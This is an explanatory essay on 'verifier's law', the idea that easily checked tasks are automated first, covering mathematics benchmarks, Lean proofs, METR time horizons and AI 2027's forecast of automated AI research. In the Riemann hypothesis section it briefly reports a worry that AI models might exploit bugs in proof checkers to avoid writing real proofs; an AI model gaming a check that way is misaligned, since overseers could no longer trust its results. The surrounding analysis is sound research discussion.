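# Verifier's law as a forecasting tool: which work AI automates first

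## What verifier's law says and how it becomes a forecast

Verifier's law is the claim that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. Jason Wei, an AI researcher who helped create OpenAI's o1 model and later moved to Meta, named it in July 2025 in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. The law is about training, but forecasters use it, or the same reasoning under other names, to predict the order in which AI will take over different kinds of work. They expect mathematics and programming to go first and AI research to follow, with strategy, writing and research taste (the skill of choosing which questions are worth pursuing) some way behind.

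The law is appealing partly because it offers an explanation for why AI models are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others that look no harder. Researchers call this unevenness the jagged frontier, a term that Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, traces to a study co-authored by Ethan Mollick. Economists are also interested, because a map of these strengths and weaknesses could help them think about employment, as The Irish Times reported in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026). If ease of checking explains which tasks AI does well, a forecaster can use how easy a task is to check to estimate roughly when AI will automate it.

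### Wei's law and its five criteria

Wei starts by observing that some tasks take much more work to solve than to check, which he calls asymmetry of verification. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in but only moments to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any user can quickly see whether the site works. Adding two 900-digit numbers is close to symmetrical, since checking the sum mostly means repeating the addition. Other tasks are harder to check than to solve. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

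The law follows from this. How easily developers can train AI on a task, Wei writes, "is proportional to how verifiable the task is", and every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI". He breaks "verifiable" down into five properties:

1. Objective truth: people agree on what counts as a good solution.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
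4. Low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions from worse to better, where a plain test would only pass or fail them.

Wei uses "proportional" loosely, giving no units and no rule for combining the five properties. He is also less strict about the last one, because most benchmarks (the standard tests on which researchers compare models) mark each answer right or wrong, and averaging over many questions still produces a graded score.

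Checks have to run many times because of how reinforcement learning works. A model makes many attempts, and the training software adjusts it towards those that score well. Each adjustment, called a gradient step, is small. One passing attempt shows that something in a long chain of choices worked but not which part, and only a comparison across a great many attempts separates skill from luck. The time each check takes therefore matters a great deal. In an invented example with 100,000 scored attempts, checks that take two seconds each and run a thousand at a time would finish in 200 seconds. If each attempt and its check together took two hours and had to happen one at a time, the same training would last nearly 23 years. Noisy scores lengthen training further, since halving the random error in an average score takes four times as many checks.

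Even a perfect check is useless if the model never succeeds, because it has no good attempt to adjust towards. Wei explains in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that developers first have a model imitate existing examples until its pass rate rises above zero, and only then let it learn from its own attempts.

People can also make a task easier to verify. An answer key lets a program mark a competition problem instantly, and good test cases do the same for code that would be tedious to read. Wei's main example of AI solving easily verified problems is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions, grades them automatically and builds on the best. It handles problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. Software can measure each proposed packing and rank it against the others, so the search can continue for as long as someone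 funds it.

### Karpathy's version, and an older one

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, explicitly used verifiability to forecast which work AI would automate. In *Verifiability*, he argues that someone predicting in the 1980s how computers would affect jobs would have looked at specifiability, meaning whether a person could write down the procedure as fixed rules, as they could for typing and bookkeeping. Developers now specify an objective and let training search for a program that meets it, so he argues that the most predictive feature of a task or job is now whether the result can be verified.

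His test is whether an AI can practise the task. The setting has to be resettable (a new attempt can start afresh), efficient (the AI can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). He expects fast progress in mathematics, code, anything resembling a puzzle with a correct answer, and optimising the time people spend watching videos, which a company can measure. He expects slower progress in creative and strategic work and in tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense, because developers must rely on imitation or hope that skill carries over from other training.

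Economists had used similar criteria for years. In 2017 Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon published 21 criteria for judging whether a task or job suits machine learning, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) lists one of them as clear feedback with definable goals and metrics, even where nobody can define the best process for reaching those goals. This closely resembles Karpathy's contrast between specifying and verifying. Another was a large digital data set that pairs inputs with outputs. That criterion matters less now, because a model with an automatic check can generate its own practice material. The researchers later scored every task in O*NET, a US database of occupations, on 23 criteria and added up the results by job, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes in *Suitability for Machine Learning Rubric*.

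### From easier training to lost jobs

Forecasts based on the law often treat three claims as one: checkable tasks are easier to train AI to do, AI will automate them earlier, and jobs made up of them will disappear first. Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the others.

Wei's law itself is that AI is easier to train on tasks that can be checked, and the mechanics of reinforcement learning directly support it. The law includes no dates. In a longer copy of his post, where he calls it "verifier's rule", Wei compares it with P = NP, a famous open question in computer science, and says that his rule doesn't cover how much time AI would need to solve a problem.

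To predict that AI will automate checkable tasks earlier, a forecaster has to make three more assumptions. The first is that developers will choose to train on those tasks. They have good reason to, and Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, summarises Karpathy's later view that verifiable fields attract training environments, so AI improves fastest in them. The second is that the check used in training matches what people want at work. It may not, because a program can pass every test and still be one that no team would want to maintain. The third is that AI gains skill more slowly by other routes. Language models learn a great deal by imitating human text, with no check on the result, and if imitation produces a hard-to-check skill first, the predicted order fails for that task.

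The claim about jobs also depends on employers and customers. The investment firm Founder Collective predicts in *Asymmetry of Verification* that the first jobs to go will be those whose output is easy to verify, including performance marketing, bookkeeping and insurance claims processing. But Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, in a passage Neuroscience News reprinted in *How Machine Learning May Change Jobs*, warn that machine learning may suit some parts of a job and not others, so its effect on employment is more complicated than replacement. Suppose AI takes over the checkable 80% of a bookkeeper's hours. The remaining 20% still needs a person, who can now serve five times as many clients. Whether bookkeepers lose work then depends on whether demand grows fivefold, which can't be predicted from how easy their work is to verify.

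Adoption takes time as well. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, accepts that AI can learn to handle unusual cases but expects that much of this learning will have to happen on real tasks inside organisations, which limits its speed. A more careful way to forecast when AI could do a job is to estimate a date for each task separately. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher did this for his own work. He gave AI a 10% chance of rebuilding an interactive web interface to a complex economic model on the first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027.

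### Wei's own predictions

Wei's post gives a rough date for only one forecast. He believes AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five criteria "in the next few years". According to *AI in 2025*, a written summary of his autumn 2025 talk to the Stanford AI Club, he guessed that AI could automate AI research by 2027 and expected software development to be "extremely and heavily accelerated". He thought plumbing repairs and hairdressing would remain "probably very hard for AI".

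Verifier's law was only one basis for these guesses. Wei also expects faster progress on digital tasks than on physical ones, on tasks that people find easy, and on tasks with plentiful data. *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, another summary, makes an exception to the data rule for tasks with a single clear metric, because reinforcement learning can generate its own data for them. Founder Collective's account lists five rules of thumb, including whether such a metric exists and whether AI can exceed human limitations.

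These predictors can conflict. Competition mathematics is hard for people and easy to check, and AI is very good at it. Translating Tlingit, an indigenous language of Alaska and Canada, is easy for a native speaker, but models struggle because so little text exists. Scarce text hurts a model mainly because it has little to imitate, which would remain a problem even if a fluent judge marked every sentence. Founder Collective therefore stretches the meaning of "verification" when it argues that every one of the rules reduces to it, with scarce data breaking the feedback loop. The guess about AI research also relies on the other predictors. The work is digital and parts of it are easy to score, but it can take years to judge whether someone chose the right project.

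### Five tasks scored

Scoring particular tasks shows which criteria are predictive. The entries below are rough judgements, and neither Wei nor Karpathy made them. The last column adds to Wei's five criteria by combining Karpathy's requirements that an attempt be resettable and efficient.

| Task | Objective truth | Fast to check | Scalable to check | Low noise | Continuous reward | Cheap to retry |
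|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming puzzle with tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Feature in a large codebase | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Choosing a research project | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Novel | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Plumbing repair | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |

The puzzle ranks first, as expected. Automated tests catch broken behaviour in the feature within minutes, but experienced engineers have to judge whether the new code will cause trouble next year, and they may disagree. Readers of a novel disagree even more and need hours to form an opinion, although many can read it at the same time.

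Anyone can see whether a repaired pipe still leaks. The plumbing repair does at least as well as the software feature on all five of Wei's criteria, so the criteria alone would suggest that AI will automate plumbing before programming. Wei predicts the reverse, for the reason given in the final column. A robot practising repairs needs a broken pipe for each attempt, time to mend it, and someone to break it again. Wei's criteria all describe checking a finished solution, and he addresses the time and effort needed to produce one only in his remarks about the speed of iteration. He extends the law to physical work, such as finding a better catalyst or a faster car design, if people build systems to measure the results quickly and at scale. A realistic simulator might meet that condition for plumbing.

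A single "no" can therefore outweigh several "yes" entries if it stops the practice loop from running, as the lack of a judge does for the novel and the expense of each attempt does for the repair. This limits the forecast. The table ranks the puzzle ahead of the feature and both ahead of the rest, but it gives no firm basis for predicting whether AI will write a good novel before it fixes a sink.

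### What would count against it

The clearest evidence against verifier's law would be a task that meets all five criteria, is easy to retry and gets serious effort from the leading developers, but that AI still can't do after years. Such a case would be hard to establish because Wei's law covers tasks that are "possible to solve" and his dated forecast covers "solvable" problems, so a defender can always reply that the task had no solution within reach. The restriction is reasonable, since no amount of checking will produce a proof of a false theorem. It becomes an excuse only when someone applies it after the fact. A usable forecast would define "solvable" in advance, for instance by counting only tasks that some person has already done.

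A forecast also needs to define "solved" carefully. In the hexagon problem, software can easily confirm that a new packing beats the old record, but confirming that no better packing exists is much harder. A forecast that AI will beat the record is therefore easy to test, but one that it will find the best possible packing may not be.

Forecasters have to score how verifiable each task is before AI masters it. People can make a task more verifiable by writing tests or answer keys, so a forecaster who scores it afterward could call it checkable just because AI has mastered it. With scores set in advance, the forecast would be wrong if AI regularly mastered hard-to-check tasks before checkable ones of similar difficulty, or if skill learned on checkable tasks carried over to other tasks so quickly that no order was visible.

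Wei's evidence cannot rule these outcomes out. He finds the law easy to believe because most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and models have solved them. But he also observes that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four criteria, and that others would struggle to catch on. This weakens his evidence, because showing that models solve easily checked tasks sooner requires a comparison with tasks that are hard to check, and most of those are missing from a sample of popular benchmarks.

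Wei's essay on benchmarks, published on the same site, shows how strong the filter is. Researchers drop a test if it takes too much work to run, lacks a single headline number, or turns out to contain grading errors. They also drop tests that models master too quickly. Wei gives an example that is awkward for his law. Models became good at summarisation and translation faster than researchers could develop good tests for them, "and so we stopped measuring those tasks". Models had succeeded at work that was hard to grade, but those successes are missing from the record he later drew on.

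The same essay describes benchmarks as incentives for the research community. If researchers put most of their effort into tasks with available scores, checkable tasks will advance first partly because more people are working on them. This hardly affects the forecast while that habit lasts, but it would matter a good deal if developers moved their money to work without ready-made scores. Part of the gap between the two kinds of task could then close without the unscored work becoming any easier to check. A better test of the forecast would use work that people chose for its value to them, whether or not it was easy to score.

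## Mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering: the work predicted to fall first

Mathematics and software are a good test of the forecast because much of this work has value apart from its use in evaluating AI. Mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis for well over a century before anyone thought of testing AI on it, and companies pay for code because they need working software.

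The strongest case for these fields being automated first is that automatic checks are useful for more than training. Developers can also use them to compare models. A deployed model can often run them on its own output, find the mistake and try again. Customers can then accept the result without having to trust whoever produced it. A model drafting a corporate strategy has almost none of this help.

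### Mathematics: answers, formal proofs and prose

How easy mathematics is to check depends on its form. The easiest check compares a final answer with a key. A formal proof takes far more work to write, because the author has to justify every step in a language that software can read. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A prose proof, the usual kind in journals, needs an expert reader, who may take months and still miss an error.

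FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, grades final answers. Its hardest problems can take a specialist days to solve. On Tier 4, its top level, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro then scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the one remaining problem that no model had solved (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*).

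The first and last of those scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and Tier 4 now has 43 problems, down from 48. Some of the early failures may therefore have been due to errors in the problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. That access doesn't seem to explain GPT-5.4 Pro's score, since the model solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25% of those it had seen.

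This rise required better models, not just repeated attempts. In October 2025 Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times, and the share of problems it solved at least once levelled off below 50%. Epoch's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that even endless runs of every model then available would solve less than 70% of the problems.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students, is a harder case for the law because it asks for written proofs. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached silver-medal standard with 28 of 42 points, writing their proofs in formal languages that software could check. A year later systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached gold-medal standard with 35 points, writing their proofs in ordinary prose. Olympiad coordinators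 graded Google's proofs, and former medallists graded OpenAI's.

The easily checked route came first, as the law predicts, but only by a year, and the prose systems then scored higher. OpenAI's researchers presented their result as progress beyond training on clear-cut automatic rewards. If they had found a reliable way to grade prose during training, the result still fits the law, because they had made the task easier to verify. If the skill carried over from problems with firm answers, forecasters should expect AI to automate hard-to-check work soon after checkable work, at least within the same field.

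### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Grading with an answer key requires someone to know the answer already, but software can check a formal proof even if nobody has solved the problem before. Epoch has moved its testing toward unsolved problems that can be checked this way. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 problems, all open in August 2026, that models must prove or disprove in Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs.

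OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on October 6, 2026, and each result took an average of three hours of model work, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). The best known paper proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Number theorists have been working through the proof, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes one who calls it a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas.

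Most of the papers rely on proofs written in prose. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, examined the release in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fewer than half of the papers came with Lean code, and OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without code because of a sign error. In about 38 of the papers with code, the code doesn't include a statement of the main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary.

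The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed, was proved on November 20, 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, proved it with Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers checked it in about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accept the proof.

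Each of those steps needs care. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and setting all three variables to zero breaks it. The checking programs can also have bugs. During 2026 AI models became good at finding them, and some people worried that a model might exploit one to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that he responded by building a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. It was ready just in time for Alpöge's release. People had worked for years to make checking as quick as it was in November.

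The law did well on the part of the job that software can check, but a person still contributed much of the direction, and readers still have no usable explanation of the proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a contrast between Alpöge's months of guided work with Claude and OpenAI's October results, most of which needed a single prompt. According to Alpöge's account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he led the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on.

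### Programming contests

Contest programming comes close to meeting all of Wei's criteria. Entrants submit code, and a judging program runs it against hidden tests within a time limit. The International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students, also awards partial marks, which gives a graded score.

In 2024 a specially trained OpenAI model finished near the middle of the human field at the International Olympiad in Informatics. In August 2025 an OpenAI system placed behind only five of the olympiad's 330 human contestants. The following month OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the main programming contest for university teams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, and the best human team solved 11.

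These results fit the forecast as well as any, but contest problems are short, self-contained and precisely worded, unlike most paid programming.

### Software engineering

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress on longer software tasks by estimating a model's time horizon. This is how long a task takes skilled people when the model succeeds at it half the time. The best model's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Models were weaker on the update's more open-ended tasks, which call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue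 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Doubling a model's time horizon does not always take the same improvement in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon could therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. All the growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes, so this distortion doesn't inflate it.

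Forecasters have struggled to keep up with progress without overcorrecting. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range from 5 to 66. Cotra then wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast had been much too conservative, and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure is much closer to her original forecast, but the comparison is loose because METR changed the tasks in between.

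AI companies haven't all advanced equally in mathematics and software. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's software index. Work in both fields is easy to check, so progress probably also depends on what developers choose to work on.

### Greenblatt's underestimate

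The most detailed evidence on how ease of checking affects AI's progress in software comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had underestimated the effect. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), he explained that he had expected time horizons on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's task suite. He now thought they were about 20 times as long, and that well over 100 times was plausible.

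Greenblatt tentatively put the 50% time horizon of public models on March 1, 2026 at between a month and several years for tasks that need no ideas beyond those already on the internet. This assumes a budget similar to the cost of hiring a person. The range is wide because he was working from a handful of demonstrations, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.

He had overlooked that a check helps both developers when they train a model, which is Wei's point, and the model when it does the job. The model can write a set of tests and then spend a very long time improving its program against them. A bad decision shows up as a failed test, and the model can fix it before it ruins the project. Several models can write separate tests to cover one another's gaps.

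Greenblatt thinks this second level matters more. He says performance drops sharply from tasks that a model can check for itself to tasks that only its developers can readily check, and much less from those to tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, forecasters should also ask who can run the check and when, which Wei's criteria leave out. FrontierMath is a partial counterexample, since models have no access to the answer key and still nearly completed Tier 4 within 14 months.

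He also tested many AI agents on two projects that he thought would take between 3 and 30 person-years, using software he had written to coordinate them. His instructions took an hour or two to write. The agents did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result rivalled a large commercial program in some respects but had bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free equivalent. The code was poor, and the agents tended to stop early or work on the wrong things until he nudged them.

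A third trial suggests a limit to this advantage. Greenblatt asked the agents to improve a piece of AI research that was already well optimised. Progress was easy to measure but required good ideas, and the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of it. Results could be checked as well as in the larger projects, so ease of checking alone can't explain the difference.

He forecast that at the end of 2026 models would have a 50% time horizon of "years to decades" on reasonably difficult tasks of the easy kind, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. Some later results support his forecast. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) presents an Epoch benchmark on which models have rebuilt entire programs without seeing the original source code. Anthropic has turned a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, and Buzzard's human-led project had five years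 of funding for the same job. But these are individual successes, and a 50% horizon also depends on how many comparable attempts failed.

A rough calculation is less favourable. Twenty times METR's 27 hours is 540 hours, or a little over three months of full-time work. A hundred times is 2,700 hours, well over a year. METR's new tasks differ from the ones Greenblatt used for comparison and also have checkable answers, so the true ratio may now be smaller. With less than a month left, a horizon of a year or more looks possible, but one of decades looks too long.

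### Whether checking is the explanation

One commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that such projects go well because they are easy to divide. When rebuilding an existing program, a worker can pick one failing test, see how the original behaves, fix that one thing and move on. A huge team whose members each stayed a few days might finish the project the same way, so the commenter suggested the real horizon could be a few days or a week. Cotra similarly thinks long software projects may be bundles of tasks that each last a few weeks.

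Greenblatt replied that he had assumed a budget up to roughly what people would cost, not unlimited labour. He accepted that the horizon could be a few days under the commenter's definition, but said that a week-long horizon under that definition would matter much more in practice than one under his own. The two explanations also overlap, because dividing work among people who don't know the whole project is safe only if something catches the damage they do, and tests catch much of it.

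Separating the effect of easy checking from that of easy division would take work that is easy to check but hard to divide. Cotra's candidate for a true year-long task is a mathematician's struggle with a hard conjecture, so the Riemann proof is useful evidence. Writing 17 million lines can be divided into smaller tasks, but finding the central idea probably can't. AI helped with both, but because Alpöge guided Claude, it is hard to say how much of the work on the central idea Claude could have done alone.

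Another objection is that passing tests is a low standard for code. In August 2025 METR studied 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. Reviewers then read 15 of its submissions and found none ready to use. Even those that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task. That group contained only four submissions, and the model is now old, but the problem persisted in a larger METR review in 2026, where maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests.

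A defender of the law can fairly reply that it predicts this pattern, in which tested behaviour improves first and readability and documentation lag. But this narrows the forecast from "software engineering falls first" to "the tested parts of software engineering fall first". The size of the remaining gap in ordinary work is still disputed. Greenblatt thought horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies were only 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google and found that METR-style estimates at 80% success were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' internal horizons. His estimates extrapolate from a general index of ability, which may account for some of the difference, but even a fraction of that gap would be a serious problem for anyone using METR's chart to predict when a job will be automated.

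Some easily checked tasks also lag for reasons unrelated to checking. The software tasks that Greenblatt thinks suit self-checking are mostly ones a model can do through typed commands, without seeing or clicking on a screen. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model that nearly completed FrontierMath Tier 4 scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use. Software can often check a completed form or calendar entry, so a forecaster who looked only at ease of checking would have had no reason to expect the model to find such chores harder than research mathematics. Percentages on different tests are not directly comparable, and the score was up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so this result is not the clear failure that would count against the law.

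## Automating AI research: coding first, research taste later

AI research includes both work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check. A researcher writes and runs experiments, which is mostly software engineering, but also decides which experiments are worth running. If the reasoning behind verifier's law is sound, AI should take over the engineering well before it takes over those decisions.

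*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a well-known forecast, made this prediction three months before Wei's post. It is a month-by-month scenario in which OpenBrain, a fictional American company, automates its own research. In one of its two endings, the company has AI far better than people at every mental task by December 2027.

### Why the scenario puts coding first

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, divides AI research into two activities. Experiment implementation means coding, running and monitoring experiments. Experiment selection, also called research taste, means thinking of experiments, ranking them and interpreting the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to automate implementation first because there is plenty of human-written code to learn from, and because developers can generate more practice data when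 results are easy to evaluate. The second reason is essentially Wei's law, and the first resembles his separate rule about plentiful data.

In the scenario, OpenBrain's model of January 2027 is almost as good as the best people at designing and implementing experiments, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile scientist at the company. By March its successor is a superhuman coder, but its research taste still lags because feedback takes longer to arrive and there is less data.

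The gap then closes quickly, partly through iterated distillation and amplification. Developers let a model use far more computing power on a problem than usual, for instance by running many copies, and keep the best results. They train a new model to reach similar results with less computing power, then repeat the process with that model. The method already worked for mathematics and code, where developers could check results against a known answer or a test. In *AI 2027*, models become good enough at judging subjective qualities to pick out good results in other kinds of work too. OpenBrain also has its AI coders build training environments in which a thousand copies of the model work together on a research problem and get higher scores for more impressive results.

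The forecast is that AI will automate coding first because code is easy to check, and research taste soon afterwards because better models will make taste easier to check. AI could automate coding on schedule even if research taste does not follow.

### From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher

The authors define a superhuman coder as an AI system that a company could use 5% of its computing budget to run in 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard across the whole job of AI research. Since that job includes coding, the definitions rule out the researcher arriving before the coder, and only the length of the gap between them is a prediction.

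Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long the step would take if people did all the research, with no increase in computing power. They consider four cases:

| What the step requires | Probability | Median time with human researchers only |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: Nothing, or almost nothing, because the first superhuman coder already has the other skills | 15% | None |
| Case 2a: New training environments that need no more computing power than the coder's did | 25% | 2 years |
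| Case 2b: New training environments that need more computing power | 30% | About 5 years |
| Case 3: A scientific advance, because engineering alone isn't enough | 30% | About 5 years |

Together these give a 15% chance of no gap. If there is a gap, its median length is 4 years, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10 years.

Only Case 3 rests on verifiability, though not entirely. Tests can show whether code works, but it is harder to evaluate whether research contributes much to its field. The authors suggest this difference may be so deep that developers will need new methods. Their other example is that a research scientist, unlike an engineer, may have to learn from very little data. They don't split the 30% between these two explanations.

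Case 2 also discusses checking, because developers may struggle to find reliable answers for training tasks such as predicting the next research breakthrough. The paper's response is that clean, secure code that does what a scientist intended is also hard to grade, and that a superhuman coder can exist only if developers have already dealt with that problem. This is a reasonable argument about a future coder, but it gives less support to forecasts based on current models, since maintainers still reject much AI-written code that passes its tests.

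The supplement bases its 15% for Case 1 partly on Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find easy can be the hardest to give a machine, and on people's general inability to guess which skills will prove difficult. It also says that taste might carry over from coding. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, another supplement, reports that two of its forecasters expected the first superhuman coder to have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading company.

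The estimate shrinks from years to months once AI does much of the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI software would progress 5 times as fast with a superhuman coder as with people working without AI, and 25 times as fast with a superhuman researcher. Four years of human work would then take almost ten months at 5 times the speed and about two months at 25 times. Their simulation increases the speed gradually from 5 to 25 times and gives a median of 0.3 years, or roughly four months. The gap is short mostly because of these multipliers, so someone could agree that taste will be hard to train and still reject the date.

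### Would the unautomated parts hold everything up?

The main objection to such large multipliers is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part used to take. If coding takes up half of a research project, making it instantaneous only doubles the project's speed. Researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to do next. Verifier's law predicts that AI will be slow to learn the last two.

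Kokotajlo and Lifland accept much of this. They suppose coding becomes about 100 times as fast but expect research overall to go only 5 times as fast. Even that is high under the simplest version of Amdahl's law, because coding would have to have taken up about 80% of research time before the speedup.

Their reply is that a company would reorganise its research around cheap coding. They multiply five guesses:

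- Giving the most valuable project all the computing power for a while: 1.5 to 3 times as fast.
- Running smaller experiments where possible: 1.2 to 2 times.
- Catching bugs early and stopping failed experiments: 1.2 to 2 times.
- Testing more in each experiment: 1.1 to 1.5 times.
- Blind spots that identical copies share: 0.8 to 1 times, which is a slowdown.

The product is about 5.8, and they settle on 5. Extending the same method to the superhuman researcher gives a multiplier of 417, which they consider too high. They replace it with 25, based mainly on informal surveys. They acknowledge that this also counts against the coder's figure.

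They also don't think that making coding easy removes the need for taste. They expect limited hardware and waiting times to cause sharply diminishing returns unless the choice of experiments improves. They asked eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best people, compared with everyone being at the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, and the authors attribute a factor of 3.25 to better experiment selection.

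In November 2026, METR reported on an 11-week examination of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year. The estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

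Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour would have to speed up to double the pace of AI progress. Progress also comes from computing power for training, so algorithms would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas too, and if that matters as much as their labour, the labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she puts the necessary speed-up today at roughly 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

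On these numbers, most of the extra speed is lost, as the objection predicts, but the pace still doubles. Cotra's calculation can't show whether the speedup has a limit, because her model assumes that faster labour can make up for scarce computing power indefinitely, with diminishing returns. Under Amdahl's law, there is a hard ceiling. If people still have to choose the experiments, that ceiling depends on how much of the work choosing them takes up.

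### How the forecast has fared

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on measurable predictions at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The group had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast.

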